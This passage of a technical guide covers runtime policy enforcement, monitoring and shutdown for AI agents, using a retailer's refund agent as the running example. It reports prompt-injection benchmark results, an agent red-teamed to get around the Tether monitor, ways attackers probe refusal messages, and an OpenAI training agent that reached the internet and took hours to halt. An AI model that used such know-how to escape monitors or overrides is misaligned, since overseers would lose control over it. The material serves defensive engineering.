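Policy authors who use this extra power also lose the automated analysis, which doesn't work on conditions about history. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. These conditions are easy to get wrong. For example, a rule might forbid a transfer within a minute of the last one. AWS warns that if the rule checks for an earlier request instead of an earlier completed transfer, the current request matches itself and the rule blocks every transfer. Cedar Analysis finds this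 kind of fault in ordinary rules.

AWS's *Temporal policies* also limits the history a rule can use to 24 hours, and each engine to 25 such rules. History doesn't carry over between sessions, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the retailer opens a session for each chat, a customer could get $450 in one chat and $450 in the next. The payment system handles every refund, so it is a better place for that limit.

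### FORGE: following information between agents

To catch leaks, the engine has to track where the information in each message came from, which adding up payments doesn't do. Suppose the service agent reads a customer's payment details and sends a summary to a claims agent, which then writes to the carrier. The claims agent's message depends on the customer's record, even though that agent never opened it.

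Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE that tracks these dependencies. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Authors write rules in Datalog, a logic language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. A rule against the leak might look like this:

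```
Private(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).
Deny(a)    :- SendOutside(a), Private(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line makes every customer record private. The next makes an event private if it depends on a private event. Because this line refers to itself, it applies across any number of agents and messages. Here, the record makes the summary private, and the summary makes the claims agent's message private. The last line blocks private messages to outsiders. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission.

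This rule would also block the refund agent's ordinary question to the carrier, because the parcel number comes from the customer's order. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its input, since nobody can tell which parts the model used. This assumption is safe, but it makes a lot of harmless work look suspicious. A better rule would check each argument separately and let a parcel number through.

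Palumbo and colleagues tested both kinds of rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions meant to divert an agent from its task. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model. The harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
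| Plus a filter that limits the agent to tools relevant to the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Plus FORGE, with rules about everything the agent has read | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Plus FORGE, with rules about individual actions and arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Rules about individual arguments stopped almost as many attacks and let the agent do nearly twice as much work, but it still could not complete about a quarter of the tasks it otherwise could. The simple tool filter might be the better choice for many companies, unless a successful attack would be very expensive.

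The results were better where the rules described a business procedure. In a system of five agents that study drug side effects, the agents need a supervisor's approval before they query a US government database of drug labels. When this requirement was only in their instructions, the agents made 40 queries without approval in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none in 15 runs. They reached the right conclusion in every run, with or without FORGE. When FORGE blocked a query, the agent received an explanation, asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

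On a customer service benchmark, FORGE raised the share of airline tasks that three newer models completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, and of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. Blocking actions can raise the success rate because an agent that learns why a cancellation is against the rules can still find the right solution. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE.

With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the engine and 0.72 milliseconds measured by the agent's software.

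FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it and the graph contains every relevant dependency. At the retailer, the graph would stop at the carrier's reply. FORGE can also use a language model to translate English policies into Datalog. It then checks that each requirement has a rule and each rule has a basis in the text, but Palumbo and colleagues say the translation carries no formal guarantee.

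### Tether: labels that stay with the data

Agents that write software pose another problem, because nobody can tell from the text of the commands they run what those commands will do. One command can start a script that opens fifty files and contacts three websites. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind and others, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network traffic. It observes the command's requests to the operating system, works out which files the command read and where it sent data, and applies the rules. If the rules allow everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards the copy.

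Tether attaches a label such as "public" or "sensitive" to every file, and the label follows the data. In one example, an agent may upload public files to a website but not the company's inventory:

1. The agent uploads `report.txt`, which is public. Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory over `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, but relabels the report as sensitive.
3. The agent runs exactly the same upload command as before. Tether denies it.

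An engine without memory would have to treat both uploads the same way. Dogwood could connect the upload to an earlier copy, but Sistla and colleagues point out that its rules can follow data through only a fixed number of copies. A single rule that uses labels covers a chain of copies of any length.

Tether's rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. This allows proofs about whole runs, whereas Cedar Analysis reasons about single requests. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties for the 24 rules in their tests, including that if an agent starts without secret data, none ever enters its context. The rules allow only actions that preserve this property, so if it holds at the start, it holds after any number of actions. A language model can write these proofs without making them less reliable, because Lean checks every step.

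The proofs cover Tether's simplified description of each command, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", but not the software that derives this description from the operating system's activity. Sistla and colleagues tested that software with random sequences of file operations and with an AI agent told to get around Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found.

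Recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks were replayed to compare Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each action.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's rules in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

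The perfect score covers only the runs whose actions Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other need someone to judge the content, for example when an agent writes harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit. Many other runs used databases or background processes, which Tether can block or refer to a person but can't yet follow. Sistla and colleagues also tested draft rules on benchmark runs and revised the drafts until they stopped blocking too much harmless work. The figures therefore partly measure how well the rules fit these benchmarks, and a company that wrote rules for its own agents might see more false alarms.

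Since real attacks are rare, most of the runs Tether blocks in ordinary use would still be harmless, as with the detectors described earlier. But in 50 of the 74 false alarms in the tests, the agent had edited protected files without being asked to, which many companies would want to know about anyway.

### Duties and exemptions

All these systems decide whether to allow an action, but they can't make one happen. Company rules often also require a follow-up action, such as "tell the fraud team within an hour of any refund over $400". Cedar can't express this kind of rule. With Dogwood, the retailer could block the next refund until the agent has sent the message, but that doesn't help if there is no next refund.

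Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose rules based on deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. Their prototype, AgenticRei, adds several kinds of rule to permissions and prohibitions:

- An obligation is a duty that comes with a permitted action.
- A dispensation releases the agent from an obligation.
- A priority rule determines which of two conflicting rules wins.

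In the main example, a payments agent may not make high-value payments on its own. Treasury approval gives it permission, and a priority rule lets that permission override the prohibition. Cedar doesn't allow this, since its prohibitions always override permissions. The approved payment creates an obligation to file a report with the US financial crime authority within 15 days, and a dispensation cancels the obligation if the recipient belongs to an exempt category.

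AgenticRei can also apply rules to categories. If a rule forbids reading health records and the company's data model lists genetic test results as a kind of health record, the rule automatically covers them. Cedar rules can refer to groups, but someone has to put each new item in the right group. Joshi and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the difference when they say that people writing Cedar rules have to list each type separately.

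The engine always registers an obligation when it permits the action, but it can't make the agent fulfil the obligation. It records the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. The retailer might do better to have ordinary software, instead of the agent, message the fraud team whenever a large refund goes through.

AgenticRei is at an earlier stage than FORGE or Tether. Joshi and colleagues measured under 10 milliseconds per decision on a single machine, most of it spent on communication between programs. They used worked examples to show what the rules can express, but did not test the system with agents under attack. The prototype only simulates the check of the treasury's credential.

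The paper also concedes that policy writers need expertise in both governance and formal logic, and that the language lacks tools to check rules for conflicts. Its payments example shows why such tools would be useful. The description requires a report only for payments above a reporting threshold, but the printed rules require one for every payment the treasury approves. The rules also don't permit small payments without approval, so if actions are denied by default, the agent couldn't make such payments unless another policy allowed them.

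### Choosing a language

| System | What a decision can depend on | Speed | What authors have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The current request | Time usually grows in proportion to the input; no figure in milliseconds | Rules about tools and arguments |
| Dogwood | Also earlier events in the session, up to 24 hours back | Can slow down as the history grows | Also time windows, and a choice between requests and results |
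| FORGE | Also dependencies between events, across agents | Median under 1 millisecond | Rules in Datalog, and recording code in every agent framework |
| Tether | Labels on files and on what the agent has read | No figure per decision; the tracing noticeably slowed the tests | Rules in Lean, plus labels and permitted addresses for each task |
| AgenticRei | The request, credentials and categories; also creates duties | Under 10 milliseconds in early measurements | Rules in formal logic and a model of the company's data |

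The speeds aren't directly comparable, because the researchers measured different things on different machines. They hardly matter for refunds anyway, since a single call to the model takes more than a second. Writing the rules is a much larger burden. Sistla and colleagues mention that practical rules for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took about five years to develop.

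The retailer can therefore start with Cedar for limits on single refunds and add a few Dogwood rules for the order date, the carrier's reply and split payments. FORGE is worth adding when several agents handle private data and pass it to one another, and Tether when agents run commands of their own. Dogwood's open-source interpreter is only for experiments, according to InfoQ, so a retailer that doesn't host its agents' gateway with AWS would have to build a reliable store of past events before using the Dogwood rules.

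## Enforcing policies and stopping agents

A policy engine returns a decision but doesn't enforce it. If the decision is "deny" and nothing blocks the refund, the customer still gets the money. The retailer needs an enforcement point that holds each tool call until the engine allows it. It also needs a way to stop the whole agent, because an agent that keeps making bad requests may eventually make one that the rules allow.

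### One refund at the gateway

AWS enforces its policies in AgentCore Gateway. The $430 refund for the coffee machine would pass through it like this:

1. The model writes a call to `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount. The harness sends it to the gateway with the refund agent's access token.
2. The gateway holds the call and checks that the token is genuine and still valid.
3. The gateway sends the policy engine the agent's identity, the name of the tool and the arguments.
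4. The engine compares them with the Cedar rules and returns "allow" or "deny".
5. The gateway records the decision.
6. If the answer is "allow", the gateway passes the call to the refund tool and returns the result. If it is "deny", the harness receives a refusal and adds it to the model's next input.

It is safer for the gateway to record the decision before passing the call on, since a crash between the two steps would otherwise leave a payment without a record. The refund tool also has to reject calls that don't come from the gateway. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the tool's credential to the gateway and not to the agent.

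Telling an agent why its action was refused helps it find a permitted way to finish its task, as happened in the FORGE tests. The reason also helps attackers, because someone who sees "over the $500 limit" can try $499 next.

The gateway can keep some tools out of the agent's sight altogether. A harness normally requests a list of the available tools before the model calls any of them. AgentCore Gateway runs the rules with the agent's identity filled in and the arguments left blank, a technique called partial evaluation. It leaves a tool t off the list if

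decision(agent, t, x) = deny for every possible x,

where x stands for the arguments. Suppose the payment system also has a tool called `change_bank_details`, which no policy lets the refund agent use. The engine would deny every call to it, so the gateway leaves it out. `issue_refund` stays on the list because the engine would allow some amounts.

Leaving forbidden tools off the list a model sees mostly prevents accidental attempts to call them. AWS slightly overstates the benefit when it says this eliminates a whole class of risk because a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. A prompt injection could include the tool's name, or the model could guess it. The gateway would still refuse the call, and that refusal provides the protection. The shorter list probably also saves some money, because the harness sends fewer tool descriptions to the model.

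### Gateway, harness or operating system

The retailer could instead check the refund in the harness, before the call leaves the agent's program, or in the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

| Place | What a rule can use | Delay | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The caller's identity, the tool and its arguments | A trip across the network, plus the decision | One set of rules for all agents, but someone has to route every tool through the gateway |
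| Harness | The same, plus the conversation and earlier steps | Very short, because the check can run in the same program | A connection to each agent framework, which needs updating when the framework changes |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network addresses, but usually not the content of a message | Short for simple blocking; detailed tracing can slow an agent noticeably | Software on every machine, and rules about files and addresses |

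A rule in the operating system could block the refund agent from contacting the payment service, but it usually couldn't distinguish a $430 refund from a $4,300 one, because the amount is inside an encrypted message. In November, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compared positions where controls can be placed, using analysis and live tests. It found that a control checks only the actions that pass through its position, and that no single position combined broad coverage with knowledge of what an action means. A sensible combination is to let the agent's machine connect only to the gateway and put the rules about amounts in the gateway.

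Checks in the harness suit agents that work mainly with files on a user's own computer, where many actions never cross a network. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that treats the model's tool call as a proposal, which the host application (the program that contains the agent) must authorise. Depending on the permission mode, the host may ask the user to confirm the action first. The harness also records events for later audit. The paper doesn't offer a formal guarantee of safety.

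AWS prefers to keep the checks outside both the agent and its tools. It accepts that checks written into their code are more robust than instructions to the model, but says they become hard to audit once scattered across many tools and services. An agent's developer can also usually switch off a check in its harness, and the agent can too if it can edit its own program. A gateway that another team runs is better protected against both.

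### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft has tried to make checks in the harness easier to manage by letting different agent frameworks share the same rules. In April, its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced a free, open-source toolkit of seven packages that companies can install separately.

| Package | Main functions |
|---|---|
| Agent OS | Policy engine that checks each action before it runs |
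| Agent Mesh | Agent identities, secure messages between agents, trust scores |
| Agent Runtime | Levels of privilege, handling of multi-step transactions, a kill switch |
| Agent SRE | Reliability targets and automatic cut-offs after repeated failures |
| Agent Compliance | Evidence for regulations and security standards |
| Agent Marketplace | Signing and checking of plugins |
| Agent Lightning | Policy checks while a model is in training |

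The policy engine accepts rules written in Cedar, Rego (a similar language) or YAML (a simple text format). It connects to existing extension points in LangChain, CrewAI and other agent frameworks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. Developers can use Microsoft's Agent Framework to build and orchestrate agents, and the toolkit to govern and audit them (Microsoft, 2026).

Microsoft reports that 99% of policy decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds. The figure presumably covers only checks against fixed rules, because a request to another machine or model would take longer.

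A newer module, the Agent Control Specification, standardises when these checks happen. Microsoft defines eight points: when the agent starts, when a user's message arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final answer, and when the agent shuts down. At each point, a policy can allow the step, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. For the refund, a check before the tool call can read the amount. A check after the call to the carrier's agent can stop a reply containing a prompt injection from reaching the model.

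The specification keeps no history between checks, so the harness has to supply a snapshot of everything the rule needs, including any earlier steps. For example, a rule might block a message on the chat service Slack if the snapshot lists a confidential document. If the harness's developer forgot to include the documents the agent has read, the rule will allow the message even if one of them is confidential.

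Microsoft calls the toolkit the first to address all ten risks on a list from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. Microsoft also promises deterministic enforcement, meaning the same request always gets the same answer. That promise is a poor fit for two of the ten risks. The toolkit uses a classifier that judges intent to detect when an attacker has changed an agent's goal, and a majority vote across models to detect false information in an agent's memory. Both methods can be wrong. In the announcement, Microsoft also cites more than 9,500 software tests but gives no figure for how many attacks the toolkit stops.

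Each agent gets a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that changes with its behaviour, which Microsoft argues is more realistic than sorting agents into trusted and untrusted. It makes sense to restrict an agent whose score is low, but a high score is a poor reason to relax a payment limit. A refund agent could earn a high score by handling 10,000 customers correctly and then read a prompt injection from the next one.

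### Fixed rules and model-based filters

A fixed rule such as "no refund over $500" gives the wrong answer only if someone wrote the wrong rule or supplied the wrong facts. A model-based filter estimates something that no simple rule can determine, such as whether a customer's message contains a prompt injection. It can miss an attack that looks like an ordinary complaint, or block a customer who writes "ignore my last message, the parcel has arrived". Claude Code's model-based reviewer made both kinds of error in the comparison with Tether.

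A stricter filter usually misses fewer attacks but flags more legitimate messages. The retailer can limit the damage from missed attacks by letting the filter add restrictions but never remove them. Suppose attackers send 20 prompt injections a month, each trying to obtain one large refund, and the filter catches 18. The fixed refund limit caps the total loss from the other two at $1,000. If a low risk score from the filter could lift that limit, the loss might be far larger.

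Microsoft points out that filters often examine text without information about which tool the agent is about to call. A suspicious sentence matters more before a payment than before a search for opening hours. Under the Agent Control Specification, the policy engine receives the filter's result along with the tool's name and arguments. A rule could then send a suspicious refund to an employee and let a suspicious search go ahead.

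Model-based monitoring also uses much more computing power than fixed rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The coffee machine refund needed about 2 cents' worth of model calls, so monitoring at the same ratio would add 0.4 cents. That is affordable for refunds, but the total becomes substantial for a company that runs models on OpenAI's scale.

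### When the policy engine is down

If the policy engine stops responding, the gateway can either block every call ("fail closed") or let every call through ("fail open"). An engine that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the retailer's agents issue ten refunds a minute, that downtime affects about 430 refunds a month, which will be delayed if the gateway fails closed and go through unchecked if it fails open.

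Blocking is the better choice for refunds, because a customer can wait 43 minutes for money and a gateway that fails open gives attackers a reason to overload the engine. The retailer can safely let through searches for opening hours. Some protective actions should also continue. If a bank uses an agent to freeze stolen cards, blocking its calls would let thieves keep spending.

Microsoft's specification fails closed, meaning that it blocks an action if the policy, the evidence the policy uses or the processing of its answer fails. The drawback is that every additional component can stop the agent when it fails. If a refund needs the policy engine, an injection filter and a fraud score, and each independently works 99.9% of the time, all three are working 99.7% of the time. Expected downtime rises from 43 minutes a month with one component to about 130 with three. Running a spare copy of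 each component would reduce it.

Failures can also occur after the engine allows a call. Suppose the refund tool pays $430, but the connection breaks before the result reaches the harness. The model reads an error message and tries again. Unless a rule counts earlier refunds, the engine allows the second call for the same reasons as the first, and the customer receives $860. To prevent this, the harness can attach a unique number to each intended refund and reuse it for every retry, and the refund tool can reject any call whose number matches a refund it has already paid.

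### Asking a person to approve

The gateway can hold requests that need judgement until an employee decides. For example, a customer might want $650 because a faulty coffee machine also damaged a kitchen worktop, and no rule about amounts can determine whether that is fair.

It can't do this for everything. If 50 agents each ask for approval 40 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take

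50 × 40 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds,

or almost 17 hours a day. That is full-time work for more than two people, and 30 seconds is barely enough to open the order and read the carrier's reply.

Reviews are also likely to get worse. If one request in 200 is bad, reviewers would see 10 bad requests a day among 1,990 good ones, and after approving a few hundred good ones they would be tempted to approve the next without reading it. AWS warns of this approval fatigue when companies use human review as their main control, although it expects people to keep a role in critical operations. Fatigue is hard to detect in the records because the log would show the same 2,000 human decisions even if reviewers spent five seconds on each request and finished in under three hours.

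Approval by risk level reserves people's attention for the requests that need it. The retailer could divide its 2,000 daily requests like this:

| Request | Who decides | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookups and questions to the carrier | Fixed rules | 1,600 |
| Refunds under $500 that meet every rule | Fixed rules; staff check a sample the next day | 340 |
| Refunds from $500 to $2,000, and smaller ones that a filter flags | One employee | 55 |
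| Refunds over $2,000 | Two employees | 5 |

At three minutes per review, up from 30 seconds, this takes three and a quarter hours a day. An attacker may respond by keeping every refund just under $500, so the limit on split payments still matters.

Microsoft's toolkit can require a quorum, or minimum number of people, to approve the largest refunds. A second approver adds little if they see the first approval and trust it, so each person should decide before learning what the others chose.

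The gateway should build the approval request from the tool call and the retailer's own records rather than the agent's description, because a hijacked agent could describe a fraudulent payment as "routine, customer verified". The approval should cover only the order and amount shown to the reviewer, so an agent that later changes $430 to $4,300 needs a new approval. A request that nobody answers within a set time should expire without a payment.

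The retailer can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting fake bad requests among the real ones and counting how many they approve. The refund tool has to reject these fakes even if a reviewer approves them.

### Ways to stop an agent

Blocking individual calls isn't enough if the refund agent keeps finding fraudulent claims that fit the rules. The retailer can then intervene in several ways, but none of them stops everything.

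| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a call | One action | The agent, which may try another action |
| Suspend the agent | The harness's loop, with its state saved | Tool calls already under way and other agents |
| Revoke its credentials | New logins with them | The model, and access tokens that haven't expired |
| Halt its model | Any further choice of actions | Programs and payments that the agent has already started |

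Suspension is usually the best first step, because staff can read the saved conversation and let the agent resume if the alarm was false. However, suspension works only if the harness responds to the command. Revoking credentials and halting the model don't depend on the harness, so they work even when it is faulty.

Access tokens can keep working after a credential is revoked, as the Entra example showed. A gateway can still block the agent from using the tools behind it by checking the agent's status on every call. The retailer can also cut off the agent's access to the model if it sends all requests to its model provider through a gateway of its own. Once that gateway refuses the agent's requests, the harness gets no further tool calls to run.

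The reliability package in Microsoft's toolkit can stop agents automatically. It includes circuit breakers, which cut off an operation when something repeatedly goes wrong. If the refund agent normally pays ten claims a minute, a breaker could suspend it at 30. The package also supports error budgets. A retailer that issues 10,000 refunds a month and accepts a 1% error rate has a monthly budget of 100 wrong refunds, and could require human approval for every refund once the agent has used it up.

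Any manager on duty should be able to suspend an agent that issues refunds, because a mistaken pause costs far less than a day of fraud. Restarting the agent is riskier and could require a second person.

### OpenAI's central halt system

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 showed why stopping an agent needs its own tested mechanism. During a training run, an agent reached the public internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent this. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In that time, a refund agent that takes 9.4 seconds per customer could pay more than 950 claims.

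OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. For research, the company has built a central system that tracks jobs and can halt them. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

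1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in a research job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

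An agent can't choose another action without another output from its model, so this design doesn't rely on the agent's harness to obey a command. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

The refund agent could complete three more refunds in 35 seconds. That is much better than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. Even an instant halt at the September alert would have come 12 minutes after the agent's first query, enough time for about 76 refunds. With a fast halt system, most of the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

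Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An attacker therefore can't free a model by disabling Control Room, but a fault in it could interrupt a lot of research. 凤凰网 reported on 10 November that Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and that the company was extending it to others.

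OpenAI's other safeguards reduce the chance that the company will need to use it. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so regular drills matter as much as the design of the safeguards.

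The system covers OpenAI's research and wouldn't stop a retailer's agent that uses a public OpenAI model. OpenAI says its public services have a more centralised design and their own ways to withdraw a model. The retailer can't rely on OpenAI to notice when the agent issues bad refunds, so it needs its own way to halt the agent.

### Work the agent has already handed on

Suppose Maria's assistant is refunding 300 customers whose parcels were on the stolen van, and a manager suspends it after 120 payments. One more payment may be under way, and the rest haven't started. If the assistant later restarts from the top of the list, it could pay the first 120 customers twice. Staff should compare the list with the payment provider's records before letting the assistant continue.

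The assistant may also have divided the list among three sub-agents, which would keep paying after it stops. The retailer should suspend the assistant first, since it might otherwise replace any sub-agents that staff suspend. Staff can then use the trace to find the sub-agents and suspend them too. If the sub-agents' credentials last only a few minutes and the assistant has to renew them, any sub-agent that staff miss will soon lose access.

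If the assistant has also asked the carrier's agent to search for the parcels, the retailer can send an A2A cancel request and withdraw any access it gave that agent, but it can't force the carrier to stop.

Agent Runtime, the package with the kill switch, can undo some completed work using sagas, which pair each step of a job with an action that reverses it. If an agent has booked a courier to collect a broken coffee machine and then ordered a replacement, a saga can cancel the order and then the courier. It can't undo an email that a customer has read, and it may not recover a refund that the customer has already spent. An agent should leave steps that are hard or impossible to reverse until last, after the checks and approvals, so that there is less to repair if it is stopped earlier.

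## How the Agent2Agent protocol passes work between agents

The retailer can suspend its own refund agent but can only ask the carrier's agent to stop. That limit follows from the design of A2A, the protocol that connects the two. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An **agent card** is the file that describes an agent and how to reach it.
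- A **task** is a piece of work with its own ID and a state, such as "working" or "completed".
- A **message** carries the conversation between the two agents.
- An **artifact** is a result of a task, such as a document or a set of data.

### Finding the carrier's agent

The retailer already knows which company delivers its parcels. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft survey of the ways agents find each other, calls this the "known partner" case. The retailer's agent can fetch the card from a fixed path on the carrier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The carrier's card might look like this:

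```json
{
  "name": "Parcel Agent",
  "description": "Traces parcels and searches depots for lost ones.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://agents.carrier.example/rpc",
     "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
    {"url": "https://agents.carrier.example/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
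  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "trace-parcel",
     "name": "Trace a parcel",
     "description": "Finds out where a parcel is and whether it is lost.",
     "tags": ["parcel", "tracking"]}
  ]
}
```

The official *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires these eight fields. A real card would usually also list login methods, and the carrier can sign it.

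The entries under `supportedInterfaces` are connection types, in the carrier's order of preference. With JSON-RPC, every request goes to one address and includes the name of the operation in its text. With HTTP+JSON, each operation has its own web address, which makes it easier to test by hand. A third type, gRPC, uses a compact binary format. The retailer's software uses the first type in the list that it supports. If it supports only HTTP+JSON, it uses the second entry here. An agent must offer the same functions over every connection type it lists, so the retailer still has access to all of them.

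Ordinary software can process the addresses, but the skills are described in plain language, so the retailer relies on its model, or on a routing table its engineers write, to decide whether this agent suits the job. The carrier can also serve a fuller card to logged-in callers, for instance to show contract customers an extra skill for compensation claims.

An agent can also get a card from a registry or from its own settings. A settings file is enough for a retailer with three carriers. A2A has no standard registry, as Ghumare points out, so a company that wants its agents to find unfamiliar suppliers has to build or buy one.

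### One question and its answer

The retailer's agent sends its question about the coffee machine as a message:

```
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.carrier.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0

{"message": {
   "messageId": "msg-881",
   "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "parts": [{"text": "Is parcel 7710 lost?"}]
}}
```

The role means only that the message comes from the calling side; no person wrote it. Without the version line, an agent would have to treat the request as version 0.3, the older format. The example leaves out the retailer's access token.

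About three seconds later, the carrier's agent returns a finished task:

```json
{"task": {
   "id": "task-301",
   "contextId": "ctx-12",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
   "artifacts": [{
     "artifactId": "result-1",
     "parts": [{"data": {"parcel": "7710", "status": "lost"}}]
   }]
}}
```

The carrier's agent created the task and chose its ID. For a question this simple, it could have replied with a single message instead, leaving the retailer no task to track or cancel.

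The answer is in an artifact because, under the specification, agents should deliver results in artifacts and use messages for conversation. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and a caller that loses its connection may miss some messages. If "lost" appeared only in a progress message, the retailer might have no copy of the answer that justified a $430 refund.

A2A doesn't define "lost". The carrier might use the word after five days without a scan, while the retailer's policy assumes that someone has searched the depot. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, credits A2A with a semantic layer that gives agents a shared understanding, but the specification's own three layers are data formats, operations and connection types. None of these would settle a disagreement about "lost", so the two companies have to agree on a definition themselves.

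The companies should also agree on how to handle retries, which can duplicate a request. Asking twice where a parcel is does no harm, but sending a compensation claim twice might create two claims. The specification allows agents to use the message ID to recognise duplicates but doesn't require it.

### The nine states of a task

The official name of each state starts with `TASK_STATE_`, which the table omits.

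| State | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | Active | The carrier's agent has accepted the request |
| `WORKING` | Active | It is searching the depot's records |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | Waiting | It needs the delivery postcode |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Waiting | It needs the sender's approval to open an unlabelled parcel |
| `COMPLETED` | Finished | It has returned an answer |
| `FAILED` | Finished | The depot's database returned an error |
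| `CANCELED` | Finished | It stopped before completing the search |
| `REJECTED` | Finished | It declined because another company carried the parcel |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | Unknown | The state is missing or unclear |

When a task enters `INPUT_REQUIRED`, its status normally includes a question. The retailer's agent answers in a new message with the same task ID, and the work continues. The harness should take the postcode from the order records, not from the model.

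`AUTH_REQUIRED` covers both missing credentials and missing human approval. Suppose the depot has found an unlabeled box that might contain the coffee machine. The carrier's agent asks the retailer, as the sender, for permission to open it. The retailer's agent can refuse, negotiate or pass the request to Maria in customer service, who approves it on the carrier's website. The carrier's agent may then resume without notifying the retailer's agent, so the retailer's agent has to keep watching the task. If the retailer's agent were doing this work for another A2A agent, it could put its own task into `AUTH_REQUIRED` and pass the request to that agent.

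The carrier's agent sets all of these states itself, so `COMPLETED` means only that the agent has reported finishing. A finished task accepts no further messages, so a follow-up question starts a new task. The retailer's agent can attach the old context ID to the new task, which lets the carrier's agent draw on the earlier conversation.

### What cancelling can and cannot do

Suppose the customer finds the coffee machine at a neighbour's house while the depot search is still running. The retailer's agent sends a cancel request with the task ID. The carrier's agent tries to stop the search and returns the task with its updated state, but the specification doesn't guarantee success, because the work may be too far along to stop. If the task has already finished, the retailer's agent gets an error instead.

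A successful cancellation doesn't undo completed work, and A2A has no operation that does. If depot staff have already opened the box, it stays open. A cancellation request also covers only one task at one agent. If the carrier's agent has asked a local courier's agent to search a van, the carrier's agent has to cancel that search itself, because the retailer doesn't know the ID of the courier's task and may not know that the courier is involved.

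Version 1.0 added a way to list tasks, which helps after an emergency stop. If the retailer's harness crashes and loses its task IDs, staff can list the tasks they are allowed to see, filter them by state and cancel each open one.

### Following a search that takes two days

The specification contradicts itself about when the remote agent must answer the first request. One passage requires an immediate response, but another makes the agent wait, by default, until the task has finished or needs something from the caller. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and considers it the most likely reason that calls time out. For a two-day depot search, the retailer should set the field `returnImmediately` to true and then follow the task in one of three ways. The table assumes that the search produces four updates.

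| Method | How news arrives | Traffic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | The retailer's agent requests the task's state at intervals | 288 requests, at one every ten minutes | News is five minutes late on average |
| Streaming | The retailer's agent keeps a connection open, and updates arrive as they happen | One connection, held for two days | A break in the connection can lose updates |
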